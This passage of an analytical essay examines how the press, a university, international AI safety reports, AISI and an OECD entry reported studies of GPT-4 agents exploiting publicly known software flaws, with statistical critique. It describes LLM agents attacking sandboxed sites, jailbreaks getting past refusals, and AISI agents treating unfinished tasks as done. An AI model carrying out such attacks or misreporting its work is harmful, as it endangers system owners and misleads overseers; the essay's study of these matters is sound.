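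The agent did much better on flaws rated "high", the next level down. It exploited all six, all of which became public after its training data ended. It also exploited four of the five medium flaws and both of those without a rating. If New Atlas had written "high or critical", its sentence would have been almost right, though only by coincidence, because the agent exploited seven of the eight flaws in those two categories, or 88%.

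The reference to "the CVE list" is also inaccurate. The agent could retrieve the description of one flaw, and the researchers had set up a target with that flaw. An agent with the whole list would first have to work out which entry, if any, applied to its target.

### The right figure under the wrong title

Waters kept three of the five facts but attributed them to the wrong paper. He credited the 87% to *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, the February paper. The CVE descriptions, the 15 one-day vulnerabilities and the comparison with ZAP and Metasploit all come from the April paper. The four authors he listed also match the April paper, since the February paper has a fifth, Qiusi Zhan. Waters (2024) repeated the mistake the same day in *Generative AI Agents Can Exploit Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, a nearly identical article on the education-technology site THE Journal. Neither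 article has a correction notice.

The success rate in the February paper was 73.3%, not 87%, on websites that the researchers had built. GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw in that study, although Waters wrote that it had failed on all of them.

The two papers also differ on the most important condition, whether the agent needs to be told about the vulnerability. In February, Fang and colleagues stressed that the agent "does not need to know the vulnerability beforehand", but in April they found that it needed a description of the vulnerability to do well. Someone who combined the percentage from Waters with the conditions from the February paper could conclude that GPT-4 breaks into 87% of websites without any information about their flaws, which neither paper found.

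### How much can 15 flaws show?

In June 2024, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI is Now Exploiting Known Vulnerabilities*, a post first published under the name of the security company Dazz, acknowledged that some people considered 15 flaws a small sample. It set the objection aside because the study still had "very important implications". The small sample, however, affects some of the claims much more than others.

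Suppose that the 15 flaws were a random sample from a much larger population. A 95% confidence interval is then a range of success rates in that population that fit the result. The method that produces it would capture the true rate in about 95% of such samples. Wilson's formula is a common choice for small samples. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of flaws and z is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

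(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 13 flaws out of 15, this gives a range of about 62% to 96%. Without descriptions, the result was one out of 15, which gives about 1% to 30%. For the 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, nine successes give about 52% to 95%. For the critical flaws, one success out of two gives about 9% to 91%, so the true success rate could be almost anything.

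The finding that the agent needs a description is well supported. The intervals with and without one do not overlap, and the comparison is stronger because the researchers used the same 15 flaws both times. Without a description, the agent failed to exploit at least 12 of the flaws it exploited with one. Chance is unlikely to explain a change that large and consistent.

The word "most" in Dark Reading's story is safer than the 87% in IBM's headline. The exact percentage is much less certain, but even the lower end of its interval is above one half.

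These intervals all assume random selection, but the researchers did not select the flaws at random. The flaws are also not fully independent, since two of them share a CVE number. The true rate for all public flaws could therefore lie well outside the range of 62% to 96%. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all public flaws resembled those in the benchmark, and that the agent could exploit 87% of those but only 20% of the rest. Its overall rate would be about 53%. Testing 1,500 flaws chosen in the same way, instead of 15, would make the interval much narrower, but that interval would still apply only to flaws of the kind the researchers could rebuild.

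A reporter could have stated the main conditions in one sentence: in sandboxed tests published in April 2024, a GPT-4 agent given descriptions of 15 selected, publicly known flaws exploited 13 of them at least once in five attempts, but without the descriptions it exploited only one.

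## Did the papers themselves claim too much?

The papers did claim too much in places. In the conclusion of the website paper, Fang and colleagues claimed "the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models", although none of their attacks had harmed anybody. The titles of all three papers were also unqualified. But the most important limit on the one-day result, the 7%, was in that paper's abstract, where journalists could hardly miss it. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher who criticised the first two papers, raised the more serious concern that the agent may have copied its attacks from the web.

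### Titles and abstracts

The title *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* suggests that language-model agents in general have this ability, but nine of the ten models that Fang and colleagues tested exploited nothing. The title is still true if "can" means only that such exploitation is possible, since one model succeeded. The paper's conclusion is more exact, because it repeats the title's claim but then adds that only GPT-4 with the CVE description can currently do this.

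By "autonomously", the researchers meant that nobody helped the agent between the start and the end of a run. They did not mean that it chose its own target or method, and their diagram of the system shows the instruction "Hack this website using ACIDRain". Shanchieh Yang, whom Gregory interviewed for IBM, thought of language models as co-pilots for a human hacker and wondered whether the study really meant no human intervention at all, which it did, but only during a run.

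The one-day paper's abstract gives the 7% success rate without vulnerability descriptions right after the 87% rate with them. From these figures, ITPro drew the opposite lesson from most other trade publications. Its article, *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*, reported the 87% but gave the loss of the descriptions its own subheading. It also quoted Yuval Wollman, president of the security company CyberProof, who said that criminals' growing interest in chatbots had not yet led to more effective attacks. Journalists could therefore report the paper's results without an alarming headline.

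The website paper's abstract is much less informative. It omits the success rate, the number of flaws found, the six hacking documents and the detailed prompt. It says that GPT-4 can find "vulnerabilities in websites in the wild", in the plural, although the trial on about 50 live websites found one flaw on one site. Schneier (2024), in *AIs Hacking Websites*, posted the title and abstract on his blog on 23 February without comment, so his readers saw the plural but not the numbers behind it. At least one reader had looked further, and wrote that the agent had been "spoon-fed 6 documents" and compared it to a beginner running other people's tools.

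The introduction to the one-day paper also claims too much in one place. Fang and colleagues ask whether agents can "autonomously hack real-world deployments" and answer yes. But a deployment is a system that somebody is using, and the researchers attacked copies of real software that they had set up and configured themselves, with nobody watching for intruders.

### "Concrete harm"

The claim about concrete harm is the hardest to defend, because the website paper reports no such harm by frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Their attacks on the 15 test flaws took place in sandboxes. For the live site, the researchers write that "no concrete harm was found", because the site recorded no personal information.

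The researchers may have meant that these were the first concrete examples of an ability that could do harm. Their experiments support that much better, although "first" would still be hard to establish. They do introduce their published claim with "we believe", but a reader who went straight to the conclusion would have taken it literally.

The same paragraph names GPT-3.5 alongside GPT-4 as a model capable of autonomous hacks. GPT-3.5 had managed one simple SQL injection.

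### "Emergent capability" and a "scaling law"

Researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In the one-day paper, Fang and colleagues write that the gap between GPT-4's 87% and every other model's 0% suggests an "emergent capability", "although more investigation is required". They cite a paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo whose title asks whether emergent abilities are a mirage. The conclusion mentions only the "possibility" of an emergent capability, and ITPro kept that word in its coverage.

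The hedge was necessary because a score that counts only complete successes can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. If an attack takes 20 correct actions in a row, a model that gets each action right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attacks (0.8²⁰), while one that gets each right 95% of the time will complete about 36% (0.95²⁰). The models in the study also differed in more than size, and the researchers noticed that the unsuccessful ones seemed much worse at using tools.

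The website paper makes a similar claim without the hedge. Fang and colleagues describe a "strong scaling law" for hacking, because GPT-3.5 did much worse than GPT-4 and the open-source models did worse still. A scaling law is normally an equation that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. The paper contains no such equation, and its results for the open-source models don't fit the idea. The researchers considered OpenChat 3.5 the most capable of these models for the task, though it has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest Llama model they tested has 70 billion. Clive Robinson, the commenter who later traced the history of "zero-day" on Schneier's blog, wrote on the day of the February post that the talk of a scaling law made him "deeply suspicious".

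### Rohlf's first critique: compared with what?

Rohlf (2024) responded to the website paper on 19 February in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*. He objected mainly that the researchers had not compared GPT-4 with existing tools. Programs such as sqlmap and Burp already find and exploit many of the same flaws, often by sending dozens or hundreds of requests until one works. Without that comparison, he argued, nobody could tell whether GPT-4 gave attackers a new advantage.

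The website paper compares GPT-4 with other language models and with the estimated cost of a human analyst, but not with any hacking software. This omission doesn't affect the claim that an agent can hack a website, but it seriously weakens the paper's suggestion that automation could make attacks much cheaper and more common, since much of the automation already existed.

Two months later, the one-day paper did test two existing tools, ZAP and Metasploit. It is unknown whether Rohlf's criticism influenced this. Fang and colleagues call the scanners "strictly weaker" than their agent, although they could not try them on every flaw. They mention Burp but did not test it, and they do not mention sqlmap.

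Some of Rohlf's other points in February are weaker. He compared the paper's count of "function calls" with the number of requests a conventional tool would send, though he admitted he was presuming the two were the same. A function call is one use of a tool by the agent. If the agent runs a Python script, a single call can send hundreds of requests, so the comparison doesn't work. He also wrote that the flaw on the live website was not exploitable, but the researchers had said only that exploiting it would have done no concrete harm.

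Rohlf noticed that in one SQL injection, the agent read source code to find out how the site built its database query. Visitors can't normally see that code, which makes the sandbox results harder to interpret. Rohlf considered this fair for widely used open-source software, but pointed out that companies usually keep their own additions private. The paper does not specify what code the agent could see.

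### Did the agent look up the attacks?

In his second critique, dated 21 April, Rohlf turned to the one-day paper. He searched for exploits, meaning ready-made code or instructions for an attack, and found public ones for 11 of the flaws. The flaws' entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue, linked to these exploits, most of which were at most a few lines long. Since the agent could search the web, he concluded that it had probably used them, and that the study showed GPT-4 working as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" that puts existing pieces together.

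Fang and colleagues don't report in the paper what the agent searched for or found. They write that many vulnerability disclosures lack step-by-step instructions, "meaning that an attacker must recreate the steps themselves", which gives the impression that the agent recreated them. If Rohlf's search was accurate, the agent often didn't need to.

The fall to 7% without the descriptions doesn't show whether the agent worked out the attacks from them or used them to search for finished exploits. It would fail without them in either case, because an agent searching for an exploit would no longer know what to look for.

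There is some evidence that the agent did not copy everything. In a flaw-by-flaw list preserved in a repost of his article, Rohlf wrote that no public exploit was available for the flaw in Peering Manager, a program for managing connections between networks. The agent exploited that flaw, which became public four months after GPT-4's training data ended. More generally, Rohlf reported public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. The agent failed on only two flaws, so it must have succeeded on at least two of the other four. (A detailed public description could still have helped it, and Rohlf may have missed an exploit.) Some of the 11 exploits may also have been posted too late for the agent to copy, after the experiment but before Rohlf looked.

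In his own test, Rohlf gave GPT-4 only a CVE description. GPT-4 failed because the description left out the number of a "file descriptor", a technical detail that the public exploits supply. The flaw appears to be the one in runc, the container software. His result suggests that the description alone was not enough in this case, but he tested a single flaw and does not describe giving GPT-4 a terminal, which an agent might have used to try different numbers until one worked. In the one-day paper, the runc attack took 10.6 actions on average, the fewest of the 15 attacks. This could mean that the agent was following published instructions, or that the attack was easy.

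With a record of the agent's searches, readers could answer most of these questions. The researchers checked by hand that no agent had looked up the flaw it was meant to exploit for the agent-teams paper in June, but they reported no such check for the April paper.

### Were the flaws too easy?

Rohlf also thought the researchers had ended up with easy flaws because they kept only those they could reproduce. He wrote that to exploit the flaw in the ticketing software alf.io, an attacker apparently only has to request a certain web address and copy a secret key from the reply.

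The agent took an average of 35.2 actions on alf.io. One successful attack on a WordPress add-on took 100 steps, 70 of them spent navigating the site. These figures are compatible with Rohlf's point, because a language model that has trouble navigating menus can take a long time to deliver even a very short exploit. In such cases the agent mostly showed persistence and an ability to use a website.

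ACIDRain, the attack on an online shop's database, was harder. The agent had to place a test order, record the fields in the checkout form, write a Python program that sent simultaneous requests, and run it. Rohlf mentions ACIDRain only to say that it has no CVE number.

Fang and colleagues cited the flaws' severity ratings as a sign that their benchmark was realistic. This doesn't answer the objection, because severity ratings measure how dangerous a flaw is, and they go up when an attack is easy to carry out.

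Rohlf wrote that the researchers had chosen flaws discovered after GPT-4's training data ended, but four of the 15 are older. He also thought the agent should have done better on the two flaws it failed to exploit. He used GPT-4 to explain the Chinese text about Hertzbeat, which casts doubt on the researchers' guess that the language had confused the agent. He suspected that a better connection to a browser would have solved the problem with Iris.

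### How much of the title survives?

Rohlf's title, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, is as unqualified as the title of the paper he criticizes. His text supports only the narrower claim that the paper doesn't prove GPT-4 can work out an exploit for itself. In ordinary usage, an intruder who breaks in with somebody else's code has still exploited the flaw. By that standard, the researchers' title is accurate even if the agent copied every attack, although the phrase "emergent capability" would then be much harder to justify.

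Which reading matters depends on who is asking. Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, recommended the April critique to Dailydave, a mailing list for security professionals. In a follow-up two days later, he passed on a reply from someone he didn't name, who argued that what counts is how fast attackers exploit flaws compared with how fast defenders patch them, and that the defenders were losing. Koshy thought this was probably a separate issue. A company with unpatched software has the same problem wherever the attacker's code came from, but someone asking what GPT-4 adds to an attacker's abilities needs to know whether a government database already linked to the code.

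Rohlf also worried that research published without supporting data reinforced a "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for cyber security and must be controlled. He claimed that language models could help defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers, but gave no data to support this.

### Why the researchers withheld the prompts

Rohlf could not check his suspicions because Fang and colleagues had not published their prompts, their code or the model's output. In the website paper, they explain that security researchers commonly describe a method without releasing the code, so that others have time to put protections in place, and that they thought the risks of publishing these details outweighed the benefits. They showed OpenAI their findings before publishing each paper, and in the one-day paper they add that OpenAI "explicitly requested" that they keep the prompts from the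 wider public. They also cite the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 as an example of prominent AI research that left out specific details. In both papers they offer to share details on request, though only with researchers in the case of the website paper, and Rohlf doesn't mention asking for them.

Rohlf considered the secrecy pointless, since the attacks were not new, attackers probably had similar tools already, and defenders would lose information they could use. He has a point about the attacks, but publishing the prompt might have helped someone who wanted to misuse the model, since the website paper's own tests show that GPT-4 did much worse without the detailed prompt. A list of the web pages the agent had visited would have answered his criticism better than the prompt, and it is harder to see the danger in publishing one.

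The researchers had faced the same difficulty with another group's work. The one-day paper compares their agent with one from a study by Phuong and colleagues, published at about the same time, which seemed to perform substantially worse. The details of that agent were "not released publicly", so the researchers could only guess at the reason, and suggested the prompt.

Fang and colleagues don't appear to have replied to Rohlf in public.

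### Kang's interviews

Daniel Kang, who led the group, was more cautious than his papers in some interviews and bolder in others. He told Dark Reading, in a remark Adams quotes in the university's article, that GPT-4 "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do", and he recommended ordinary security precautions. This position is close to Rohlf's and much milder than the phrase "concrete harm".

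Kang's claims about being first grew. In the website paper, the researchers say they are unaware of any other work that "systematically studies" agents carrying out attacks autonomously. Kang told Adams that, as far as he knew, the work was the first of its kind. Elsewhere in the same article, he leaves out "as far as I'm aware" and says his group was the first to show what such agents can do "in the context of cyber security", which covers defence as well as attack.

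Kang called the media exposure "partially due to luck", because people with large Twitter followings had come across his work and shared it. Rohlf had seen this too, and complained in February that AI experts unfamiliar with computer security were sensationalising the website paper. Neither names anyone, but if they are right, some of the exaggeration came from people who were neither the authors nor journalists.

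He told Adams, however, that he had already spoken to policymakers and congressional staff and hoped his work would inform their decisions. He also proposed giving the public a limited version of the model and letting approved developers apply for a less restricted one.

There is no direct evidence that Kang called the April flaws zero-days, since Maruccia attributed the term to him only in paraphrase. Kang's web page lists media mentions, including the Dark Reading and Register stories about GPT-4 reading advisories, but none of the zero-day headlines. He did put the term in the title of the agent-teams paper.

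A year later, Kang (2025) questioned that paper's result himself in *CVE-Bench*, a talk on a new benchmark. He said he was "picking on my own lab" and asked whether AI could really find 60% of exploits in the wild. On the new set of 40 critical flaws, the success rate without descriptions was about 10%. He frankly admitted that a small benchmark can mislead, but he still described the old one too generously. His 60% is higher than the figure in either version of the paper, and he called the 15 flaws "random" when the group had included only those it could exploit by hand.

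### The funding and the university's article

The website paper's acknowledgements thank Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded a lot of work on the risks of advanced AI, "for funding this research in part". Adams repeats this, and Kang's web page lists Open Philanthropy among his supporters, along with Google, the National Science Foundation and the grant programme Emergent Ventures. The one-day paper has no funding statement. Rohlf doesn't mention the funding in either of his critiques.

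Universities often publicise research through press releases, which can exaggerate the findings before journalists report them. Sumner and colleagues examined this in a 2014 study of health research in the BMJ, a medical journal. They compared universities' press releases with the journal articles behind them and the news stories that followed, and found that exaggeration in the news was more common when the press release already contained it. Because the study was observational, it does not show that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Both writers might have exaggerated a striking result independently. The findings also may not apply to news about computer security.

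The University of Illinois published Adams's article on 2 May 2024, after the stories in New Scientist, The Register and Dark Reading that it quotes, so the article can't have influenced them.

The article does exaggerate, though. Adams writes that the tests "demonstrated" that agents could hack websites more quickly and cheaply than people. The researchers estimated the human's time from a few of the attacks they had carried out themselves, rather than timing the agent against a human professional, and called their cost figures "rough approximations". Adams also quotes their sentence about finding vulnerabilities in real-world websites, again without saying that they found only one.

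## How did governments use the findings in risk assessments?

The 87% figure that made headlines in April 2024 is missing from the cyber sections of the first two international reports on AI safety. In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) cited the website paper as evidence that AI could hack "a highly insecure website", a modest description of what Fang and colleagues had done. Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stated that teams of agents could find "previously unknown" flaws, though none of the three papers had shown this. The 87% figure did reach an intergovernmental database run by the OECD, though in an entry written by a language model.

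### "A highly insecure website"

In the interim report, an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed research on the risks of AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, listed the report among its own publications in its *Fourth progress report*, shortly before an AI summit in Seoul. Bengio's group completed the full report in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, thirteen months later. The interim and full reports appeared within a year of the website paper, so they show how experts writing for governments treated this research while it was new.

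In the interim report's section on cyber attacks, the group wrote that AI systems could complete basic security exercises on their own, as well as "narrow cyber tasks such as hacking a highly insecure website". The group cited four sources. Judging by their titles, three are about penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), automated cyber attacks in general, and gaining extra privileges on Linux computers. The fourth is the website paper, presumably the source of the example.

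The phrase "highly insecure" fits test sites that the researchers had deliberately built with flaws, and it discourages readers from applying the result to ordinary websites. The group left out the 73.3% success rate, the trial on live websites, the "scaling law" and the claim about "concrete harm".

The next sentence of the interim report is harder to reconcile with the website paper. The group wrote that existing models appeared unable to carry out multi-step tasks that require "longer horizon planning", and cited the website paper for this too. But Fang and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 could complete a SQL union attack that took 44 actions on average. The citation makes sense if the group meant the four flaws that GPT-4 failed to exploit, or much longer operations, such as breaking into a company's network and moving through it. The group didn't explain which it meant.

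The section's only figure is a diagram based on the website paper. According to the caption, "a novice hacker" gives the model textbooks and other security information and tells it to interact with a website. The model then finds an attack by trial and error and returns the details. In the experiment, the researchers, not a novice, supplied the documents and the detailed prompt, and GPT-4 did far worse without them. A novice could have found the documents on the public web but would have had to write an equally good prompt.

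The group also wrote, without citing a source, that AI reduces the "technical know-how" needed for cyber attacks. The diagram is the closest thing to evidence for this claim in the section, but Fang and colleagues had measured what GPT-4 could do with their help. Testing how much GPT-4 adds to a beginner's abilities would require giving it to some beginners and comparing them with others who had only a search engine.

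Despite the diagram, the group concluded that there was "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated tasks in a way that would favour attackers over defenders.

### The one-day problem without the one-day paper

The cyber section of the interim report does not cite the one-day paper, which had appeared by mid-April, about a month before the report. The date alone does not explain the omission, because the report's reference list includes at least one other paper from that April, a Google DeepMind study of how to evaluate AI systems. The people who wrote the cyber section may have finished before their colleagues did.

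Even so, the section contains the practical point behind the one-day paper. The group wrote that installing patches takes time and labour, so attackers can still break into systems that nobody has patched yet. These are one-day vulnerabilities, though the group didn't use the term or cite a source. Security specialists knew about the problem long before GPT-4, so the resemblance is not evidence that the group took the idea from Fang and colleagues.

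In the same paragraph, they cited *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a 2024 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. They used it and a 2020 study by a Georgetown University research centre to support the view that better AI will strengthen defences as well as attacks.

Bengio's group returned to slow patching in the *International AI Safety Report* and this time gave an example. Heartbleed, a famous flaw in encryption software, continued to expose systems for weeks after a patch was available because administrators were slow to install it. For a government that wants to know whether known flaws are dangerous, this is better evidence than a sandbox test because it concerns systems that people were using. But it can't show whether AI makes the danger worse, since no AI was involved.

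The group also wrote that state-sponsored hackers had reportedly used AI to analyse publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, as well as for tasks such as translating technical papers and fixing errors in scripts. This was evidence about real attackers, whom Fang and colleagues did not study. But a hacker who asks a chatbot about a known flaw still does most of the work of an attack, whereas the agent in the one-day paper carried out the attack by itself.

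### How "unknown to the agent" became "previously unknown"

The agent-teams paper came out a month after the interim report. In the *International AI Safety Report*, the group wrote, as an example of progress since the interim report, that teams of agents can collaborate to "find previously unknown ('zero-day') vulnerabilities, albeit not highly complicated ones". The group appears to cite the agent-teams paper for this, since the sentence closely follows the paper's title.

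Fang and colleagues had called these published flaws "unknown to the agent ahead of time". Without the words "to the agent", the phrase describes flaws that nobody had discovered. The Register had similarly dropped the words "in a system" from its definition of a one-day vulnerability.

Bengio's group also changed the verb, writing that agents can "find" zero-days, where Fang and colleagues had written "exploit" in their title. "Find" is fair by itself, because the agents had to locate each flaw on the test site. But combined with "previously unknown", it suggests that the agents discovered new flaws in software, a reading Schneier had ruled out on his blog in June 2024.

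The mistake is easy to miss because the same section includes a real discovery. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for flaws in software, had found a "previously unknown exploitable vulnerability" in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the discovery led to a fix. The group used "previously unknown" both for this flaw, which was new to everyone, and for flaws already in a public catalogue. Readers would have to look up the sources to learn that only the SQLite case shows that AI can discover a new flaw.

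The report's list of definitions describes a zero-day as "an undiscovered or unpatched security flaw in software or hardware". "Unpatched" is as ambiguous here as it was in April 2024. If it refers to fixes that an operator hasn't installed, every one-day vulnerability would also be a zero-day. Even under this broad definition, the sentence about agent teams is still wrong, because "previously unknown" rules out published flaws.

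The group mentioned one limitation, that the flaws were "not highly complicated". It did not mention that all the flaws were in open-source web software, that the agents had a login, or that the experiment took place in sandboxes. It also left out the success rate, so it had no figure to correct when the researchers lowered the rate in their revision two months later.

At the end of the agent-teams paper, Fang and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether agents would help attackers or defenders more, and Bengio's group came to the same view. The group was more careful about what had already happened. Fang and colleagues wrote that "black-hat actors", meaning criminal hackers, could now use AI agents to hack websites, while Bengio's group wrote that no published system had yet carried out a real-world intrusion into a network by itself.

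### What replaced the 2024 papers as evidence

The two editions differ in more than their treatment of the Illinois papers. The table compares their sections on cyber attacks.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | Full report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | No substantial evidence yet that AI can automate sophisticated tasks in a way that favours attackers | "Growing but currently limited risks" |
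| What AI can do | Basic exercises and narrow tasks, such as hacking a highly insecure website | Tasks of low and medium complexity, including finding and exploiting flaws in real open-source software |
| What AI can't do | Multi-step tasks that need longer-range planning | Beat human experts or cope well with complex scenarios |
| Who could use it | A "novice hacker", in the diagram | Attackers of varying skill, though experts still have to contribute their own knowledge |
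| Figure | Diagram based on the website paper | Chart of test scores for successive models |

The stronger wording of January 2025 was based mainly on newer evidence. Some came from the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams competed to build systems that find, exploit and fix flaws in real open-source projects. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the competition. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities in a test based on the challenge, compared with 21% for the four-months-older GPT-4o. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the best score rose from 10% for a model released in March 2024 to 17.5% for one released in June. On OpenAI's high-school-level exercises, scores rose from 20% to 43%.

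These tests have an advantage over the Illinois papers for assessing risk, because they run successive models on the same tasks and so can show a trend. Fang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with weaker models available at about the same time, which provides little evidence of how quickly the ability was improving.

Cybench also helps answer Gregory's question for IBM about how a human professional would have done, because its exercises have known solution times from human competitions. Models working without guidance could not solve any exercise that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. This gives officials a better sense of difficulty than a percentage of 15 flaws does. The group still listed the general lack of human baselines as a gap in the evidence.

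A headline saying that o1 finds 79% of vulnerabilities would be as misleading as the ones that said GPT-4 exploits 87%. The group didn't say how many flaws were in the test, how they were selected or how many attempts o1 had. Systems that look for flaws in software also usually have its source code, as the group explained elsewhere in the section, but an intruder often doesn't. The gap between 79% on one test and 17.5% on another, for models released within a few months of each other, shows how much such figures depend on the task.

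Bengio's group gave general warnings about benchmarks that also apply to the Illinois papers, although it did not connect the warnings to those papers. A model's scores can be too high if its training data included the tasks or published solutions to them. Fang and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing dates, but they did not address Rohlf's concern that the agent had looked up solutions on the web during the test.

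The second warning is that scores can be too low, because they usually count a near miss as a failure. A human operator could complete an attack that the model had almost finished. For example, GPT-4 identified four flaws without a description but failed to exploit them, and a skilled attacker might have been able to use them. The 7% score in the one-day paper may therefore understate how useful the agent would be to an expert.

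### AISI's own tests

While Bengio's group was reviewing other people's research, AISI ran its own tests on five publicly available language models in April. AISI (2024) published the results on 20 May in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, a post that names none of the Illinois papers. AISI identified the models only by colours, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 was one of them.

For the cyber test, AISI used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must solve a security problem to find a hidden piece of text (the flag). It took 83 challenges from a high-school competition and 12 from a university competition. Experts wrote another ten privately, so that the answers could not be in the models' training data. The models could run programs, type commands in a terminal and edit files, so they were agents in the same sense as those at Illinois. For the harder challenges, AISI added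 software from a study by Shao and colleagues that Bengio's group had cited in the interim report as evidence of what models could not do.

The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. At university level, they sometimes reverse-engineered a file (worked out what a program does from its finished form), but they made no progress on any other type of problem. They did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain their successes.

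According to a footnote, AISI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts. This is the same kind of measure as the best-of-five rate, but it gives lower scores for the same ability. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it would solve about 66% of such challenges within three attempts (1 − 0.7³) and about 83% within five (1 − 0.7⁵). Any comparison of AISI's scores with those from Illinois has to account for this, as well as for the difference in tasks.

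AISI separately tested the models' general abilities as agents, on tasks sorted by how long an expert software engineer would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a problem on a Linux machine, would take less than an hour, and long ones, such as building a web application, could take four to 20 hours. Two models completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks, and a third model completed less than 10%. None completed a long task. AISI averaged these figures over all the runs, so they are more like the single-attempt rate.

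On short tasks, the models often made small errors, such as syntax mistakes in their code. On long tasks, they started with good plans but then did not test their work properly or failed to correct early mistakes. Sometimes they treated part of the task as finished when it was not.

These results support the cautious view in the interim report, especially on long tasks, though Bengio's group did not cite them in the cyber section. They don't contradict the 87% figure, because an agent that fails a university-level challenge may still be able to exploit a published flaw when the description tells it what to look for. The long tasks were not attacks. AISI also acknowledged that the public challenges were designed for teaching and might not cover the most relevant skills. Despite its small and selective sample, the one-day paper was more relevant to a government that wanted to know about attacks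 on unpatched software.

AISI also tested four of the models with simple "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse harmful questions. All four models answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The questions were not specifically about hacking, but the result suggests that a government could not rely on refusals to stop people from using whatever hacking ability a model had.

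AISI called its results a snapshot, warned that models might perform differently "in the wild", and wrote that its tests could not establish whether a model was safe or unsafe. It planned longer cyber tests in realistic settings and was also interested in systems of several interacting agents. The agent-teams paper, published the following month, tested such a system.

AISI continued to build its own evidence. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published after AISI had been renamed the AI Security Institute, was its first public analysis of trends and draws on two years of its tests. A government with its own test results can check the conditions behind a figure without asking outside researchers for the prompt.

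### A German assessment that seems to contradict the headlines

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was also cautious. According to heise's *BSI*, the office concluded that AI that independently recognises and exploits zero-day vulnerabilities was "not yet a reality". It also knew of no tool that could automate the whole process, from choosing a target to breaking into it. "Agents that can independently compromise any infrastructure are not yet available," it wrote, and it thought they were unlikely to become available in the near future.

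If the BSI was using "zero-day" in the ordinary sense, its first statement is consistent with the Illinois research, because the agents there had attacked only published flaws. It appears to conflict only with the New Atlas headline about GPT-4 hacking zero-days with a 53% success rate. The statement about infrastructure concerns a much greater capability than the papers do. Fang and colleagues never claimed that their agents could break into an arbitrary system, and they gave each agent its target.

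### The OECD's automated entry

Among intergovernmental sources, the OECD's incident monitor uses the 87% figure most directly, in an entry titled *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities*. The entry's main text consists of a short summary and a short explanation of why the monitor included the study, both labelled "AI generated".

The summary and explanation in the OECD entry are inconsistent. The summary correctly says that GPT-4 exploits flaws "by reading public advisories", but the explanation says it exploits "zero-day vulnerabilities", which in the ordinary sense have no public advisories. Maruccia's TechSpot story combined the same two ideas. The explanation also calls zero-days "critical security flaws", although few of the flaws in the study were rated critical.

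The explanation refers to "the article", so the model seems to have worked from a news story instead of the paper. If that story called the flaws zero-days, the model repeated a journalist's mistake. If it used a phrase like "disclosed but not patched", the model may have drawn the same wrong conclusion as several journalists.

The monitor distinguishes between incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, and hazards, in which it could plausibly do so. The entry classes the study as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm but criminals could use the ability in attacks. That classification would still be right if the entry were corrected, because an agent that exploits known flaws could plausibly harm organisations that are slow to update. Needing a CVE description would not hinder an attacker much, since the descriptions are public. But the entry gives the wrong reason for the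 classification, because it describes a threat that updating can't prevent and leaves out the 7% result, which is evidence against that threat.

The entry also has standard labels, which list businesses, governments and the general public as affected, and damage to property, reputation and human rights among the types of harm. The experiment's only targets were the researchers' own sandboxes. The word "hazard" marks these harms as hypothetical, but someone who counted or filtered entries by type of harm could easily miss this.

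### How the record preserves the error

An automated record of this kind can make a mistake last longer, partly by leaving out details that would reveal it. Maruccia's story contained enough detail for a reader to notice the contradiction and point it out in the comments. A summary of a few sentences has little room for such details, and it doesn't include the comments.

If a news site corrected its story, the entry that copied it would keep the old wording until a person or a program updated it.

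Someone who has read that GPT-4 exploits zero-days may also take the entry on an OECD website as independent confirmation, when it may only summarize what they already read.

Experts can make such mistakes without automation, as the sentence about "previously unknown" flaws shows. But Bengio's group cited the agent-teams paper for that sentence, and readers who check it will find a list of flaws with CVE numbers. The OECD entry refers readers to news articles, which may repeat the same error.

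The entry carries a disclaimer that users should not report its contents as the official views of the OECD or its member countries, so it would be wrong to write that the OECD considers GPT-4 a hazard or says that the model exploits zero-days. The disclaimer is standard wording and does not mean that anyone doubted this entry. It concerns whose views the entry represents, so a reader could take it seriously and still assume that somebody had checked the facts.

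OECD's *German Authorities Warn of Increased AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an entry from August, carries the same disclaimer and "AI generated" label. According to its summary, the BSI and other German agencies now warn that attackers increasingly use advanced AI models to automate their attacks. That would be a marked change from the BSI's earlier assessment, but the agencies' own warning is the more reliable source.

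## What part did the findings play in debates over AI legislation?

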